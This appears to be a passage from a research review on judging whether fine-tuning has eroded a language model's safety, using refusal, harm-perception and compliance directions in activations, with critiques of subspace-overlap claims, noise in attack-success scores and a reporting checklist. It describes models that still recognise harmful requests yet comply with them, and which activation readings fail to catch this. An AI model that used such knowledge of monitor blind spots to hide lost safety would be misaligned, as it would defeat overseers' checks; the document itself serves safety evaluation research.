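Separation does less well in the audit by Han and Takahashi. Across their 20 models, its rank correlation with the loss of Safety is about −0.24, close to the cosine's. Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder, the two coding models that the cosine missed, both kept 95% of the original separation. Separation may work better for guard models because their job is to tell harmful text from harmless text, while a chat model can tell them apart and still answer harmful prompts.

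Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3 8B after benign fine-tuning. They built a direction from harmful and harmless prompts to measure whether the model represents a prompt as harmful. They then projected activations at the end of each prompt in DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, onto this direction and their compliance direction.

After fine-tuning, the projection onto the compliance direction rose considerably from the middle layers onwards. The projection onto the harm-perception direction rose only slightly and stayed near zero. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separated. The team concludes that the model could still recognise harmful requests but had become more likely to comply with them.

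The evidence that harm perception was unaffected is incomplete. The team defines the harm-perception direction as harmless minus harmful, so the slight rise would mean that harmful prompts had moved a little towards the harmless side. The team says it cannot tell from the projections whether the model has come to see harmful prompts as harmless. The plots are suggestive, but they don't measure the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and the projections come from a single model. Still, the conclusion is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that classifiers could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in coding models that answered nearly all the harmful requests.

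If a model does keep its perception of harm while becoming more compliant, several common readings would miss the loss of safety.

| Reading | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Projection onto a harmfulness direction | Little change, so it misses the loss |
| Classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts | Still accurate, so it misses the loss |
| Cosine of the rebuilt refusal direction | Stays high if harm accounts for most of the difference between the prompts |
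| Projection of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones | No change if compliance rises equally for both |
| Projection of harmful prompts onto the original refusal direction | Falls, provided the direction tracks refusing more than harm |
| Projection onto a compliance direction | Rises, so it detects the loss |
| Projection of the weight change onto a danger direction | Probably rises, but may also rise with changes in style |

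The third row could explain the two coding models. A direction built from harmful and harmless prompts can stay almost the same as long as the model still distinguishes them, even if later layers no longer turn that distinction into a refusal. Directions built by comparing refusals with answers to the same requests avoid this problem.

### Overlapping subspaces

Ponkshe and colleagues raise a more general objection, that safety has no linear subspace of its own. On their overlap measure, which runs from 0 to 1, two random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, in a space with d dimensions, have an expected score of

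max(k₁, k₂) / d

The team compared activations for 5,000 mathematics problems with activations for two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, using a 400-dimensional subspace for each set in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Two such subspaces would overlap by about 0.10 by chance. All the overlaps were above that level, and the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems.

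However, two sets of activations can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful prompts give the activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and harmless prompts give (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Both sets span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1. But the first number is 2 for every harmful prompt and −2 for every harmless one, so a single direction separates them. A projection onto that direction depends on the sign, which the overlap measure discards.

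A weight change and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1, even if one makes the model safer and the other less safe. The paper's claim that safety is "not linearly separable" therefore goes further than its overlap results support.

Someone who uses refusal directions could also object that the team recorded activations at the last token the model generated, whereas these directions usually come from the template tokens before the response begins. A signal that helps determine how the model responds might have faded by the end.

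The team's experiments on weights are harder to rebut. They took the main directions of the weight change that alignment had produced, and kept only the part of a later fine-tuning update that lay along them. Compared with keeping the same number of random directions, this preserved more of the accuracy gain from mathematics training and more of the increase in harmfulness from harmful training. Any training seems to have a large effect along these main directions.

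The team then removed those directions from an update trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, so the removal did not remove only what the model had learned from the harmful examples. Results were similar when the safety training used DPO, the method behind Wang and colleagues' safety direction.

The two effects are not equally strong in every model, though. In the paper's results for Qwen2.5 7B on the mixed data, keeping half of the directions gave 75% accuracy whether they were the main ones or random ones. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.60 with the main directions and 1.48 with random ones. This small difference suggests that the main directions had slightly more to do with harm than with mathematics in this model.

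These results are a good reason to doubt defences that filter out a whole "safety subspace". They matter less for a refusal direction, a single signed vector that researchers can test by adding and removing it. Danger directions fall in between, because they are also signed but the general effects of training may account for much of a projection onto one. Only a matched training run on harmless answers would show how much.

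A direction can be a useful measure of safety even if other abilities share it. Harmless training will then cause some false alarms, and the measure's usefulness depends on how many there are.

### Noise in the behavioural scores

Poor agreement between a reading and a model's behaviour can also come from noise in ASR and similar scores. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds for each combination, and tested the models on SORRY-Bench. They repeated some tests on the same model at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model choose its words partly at random. Scores generally varied more between repetitions for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

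One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user for a racist request in one sample and complied with the same request in another. Activations at the end of the prompt are the same in both samples, because the model has not yet generated any words. A reading taken there could at best predict how often the model complies.

Five models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds got different scores, even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. With random sampling as well, the widest gap was nine percentage points. These differences could serve as a demanding test of a direction. Readings that ranked the five models in the order of their scores would reflect more than the choice of dataset or the length of training.

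Noise also limits the correlation that even a perfect reading could achieve. If a share R of the variation in scores reflects real differences between models and the rest is noise, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √R

With R = 0.7, a perfect reading would have a correlation of about 0.84. In Han and Takahashi's audit, ten of the 20 models changed by less than four points on Safety, so noise may explain much of the ranking among those ten.

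The judges' labels are also uncertain. Any two of the audit's three judges agreed on 36% to 54% of responses. An additional AI judge agreed with their majority vote on 79% of a sample from HarmBench but only 53% of a sample on cyber misuse. Some majority labels look wrong. For example, the judges marked an ordinary answer about the age of the Pokémon character Pikachu as a refusal. Such errors could hide part of a real link between direction and behaviour, but they are unlikely to explain all of the 13-point losses in the two coding models.

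ASR also counts every harmful answer equally. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Toxicity rose after Mistral was fine-tuned on Dolly but changed much less in Llama, even though Llama fulfilled more requests than before. A direction that tracks refusal should reflect how many requests the model fulfils, but there is no particular reason to expect it to reflect how toxic the answers are.

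### What a credible reading should report

The papers leave out details that would help explain many of the disagreements above. Researchers who use a direction to judge a fine-tuned model should report at least the following.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source dataset and any filtering | Two safety datasets can give directions with a cosine as low as 0.39 in the same unmodified model |
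| Contrast set | Subtracting answered harmful requests instead of harmless ones gave a cosine of 0.47 |
| Layer and token, with the rule for choosing them | Changing them can shift a cosine by about 0.5 |
| Starting model | A low cosine may mean that the model never had the safety training |
| Sign and size of the projection, besides the cosine | A turned direction can accompany a safer or a less safe model |
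| Seeds, temperature and judge | Differences in randomness alone produced a nine-point range |
| Test prompts from a dataset not used to build the direction | Shared or reworded prompts exaggerate agreement |
| Over-refusal | A model can give fewer harmful answers because it refuses more of everything |

The audit partly meets the standard for test prompts. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to build directions and the rest for testing. The two groups shared no prompts, but they came from the same benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to requests written in another style.

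These details should come with a removal test in the fine-tuned model, because a direction can separate the prompts but account for little of the refusal, as it did in the Llama model after replay.

Fraser and colleagues recommend changing one variable at a time and repeating runs, despite the cost. To study directions this way, researchers would fine-tune several copies of one model with different seeds, choose the layer and the warning level before measuring any behaviour, and then test the predictions on new models.

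A simpler test is to send the model 100 harmful requests, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) with a standard error of at most five percentage points and needs no access to the model's activations. Reading a direction is worth the extra work if it predicts something this test would miss, such as which of two models with an ASR of zero will lose its safety first under further fine-tuning.
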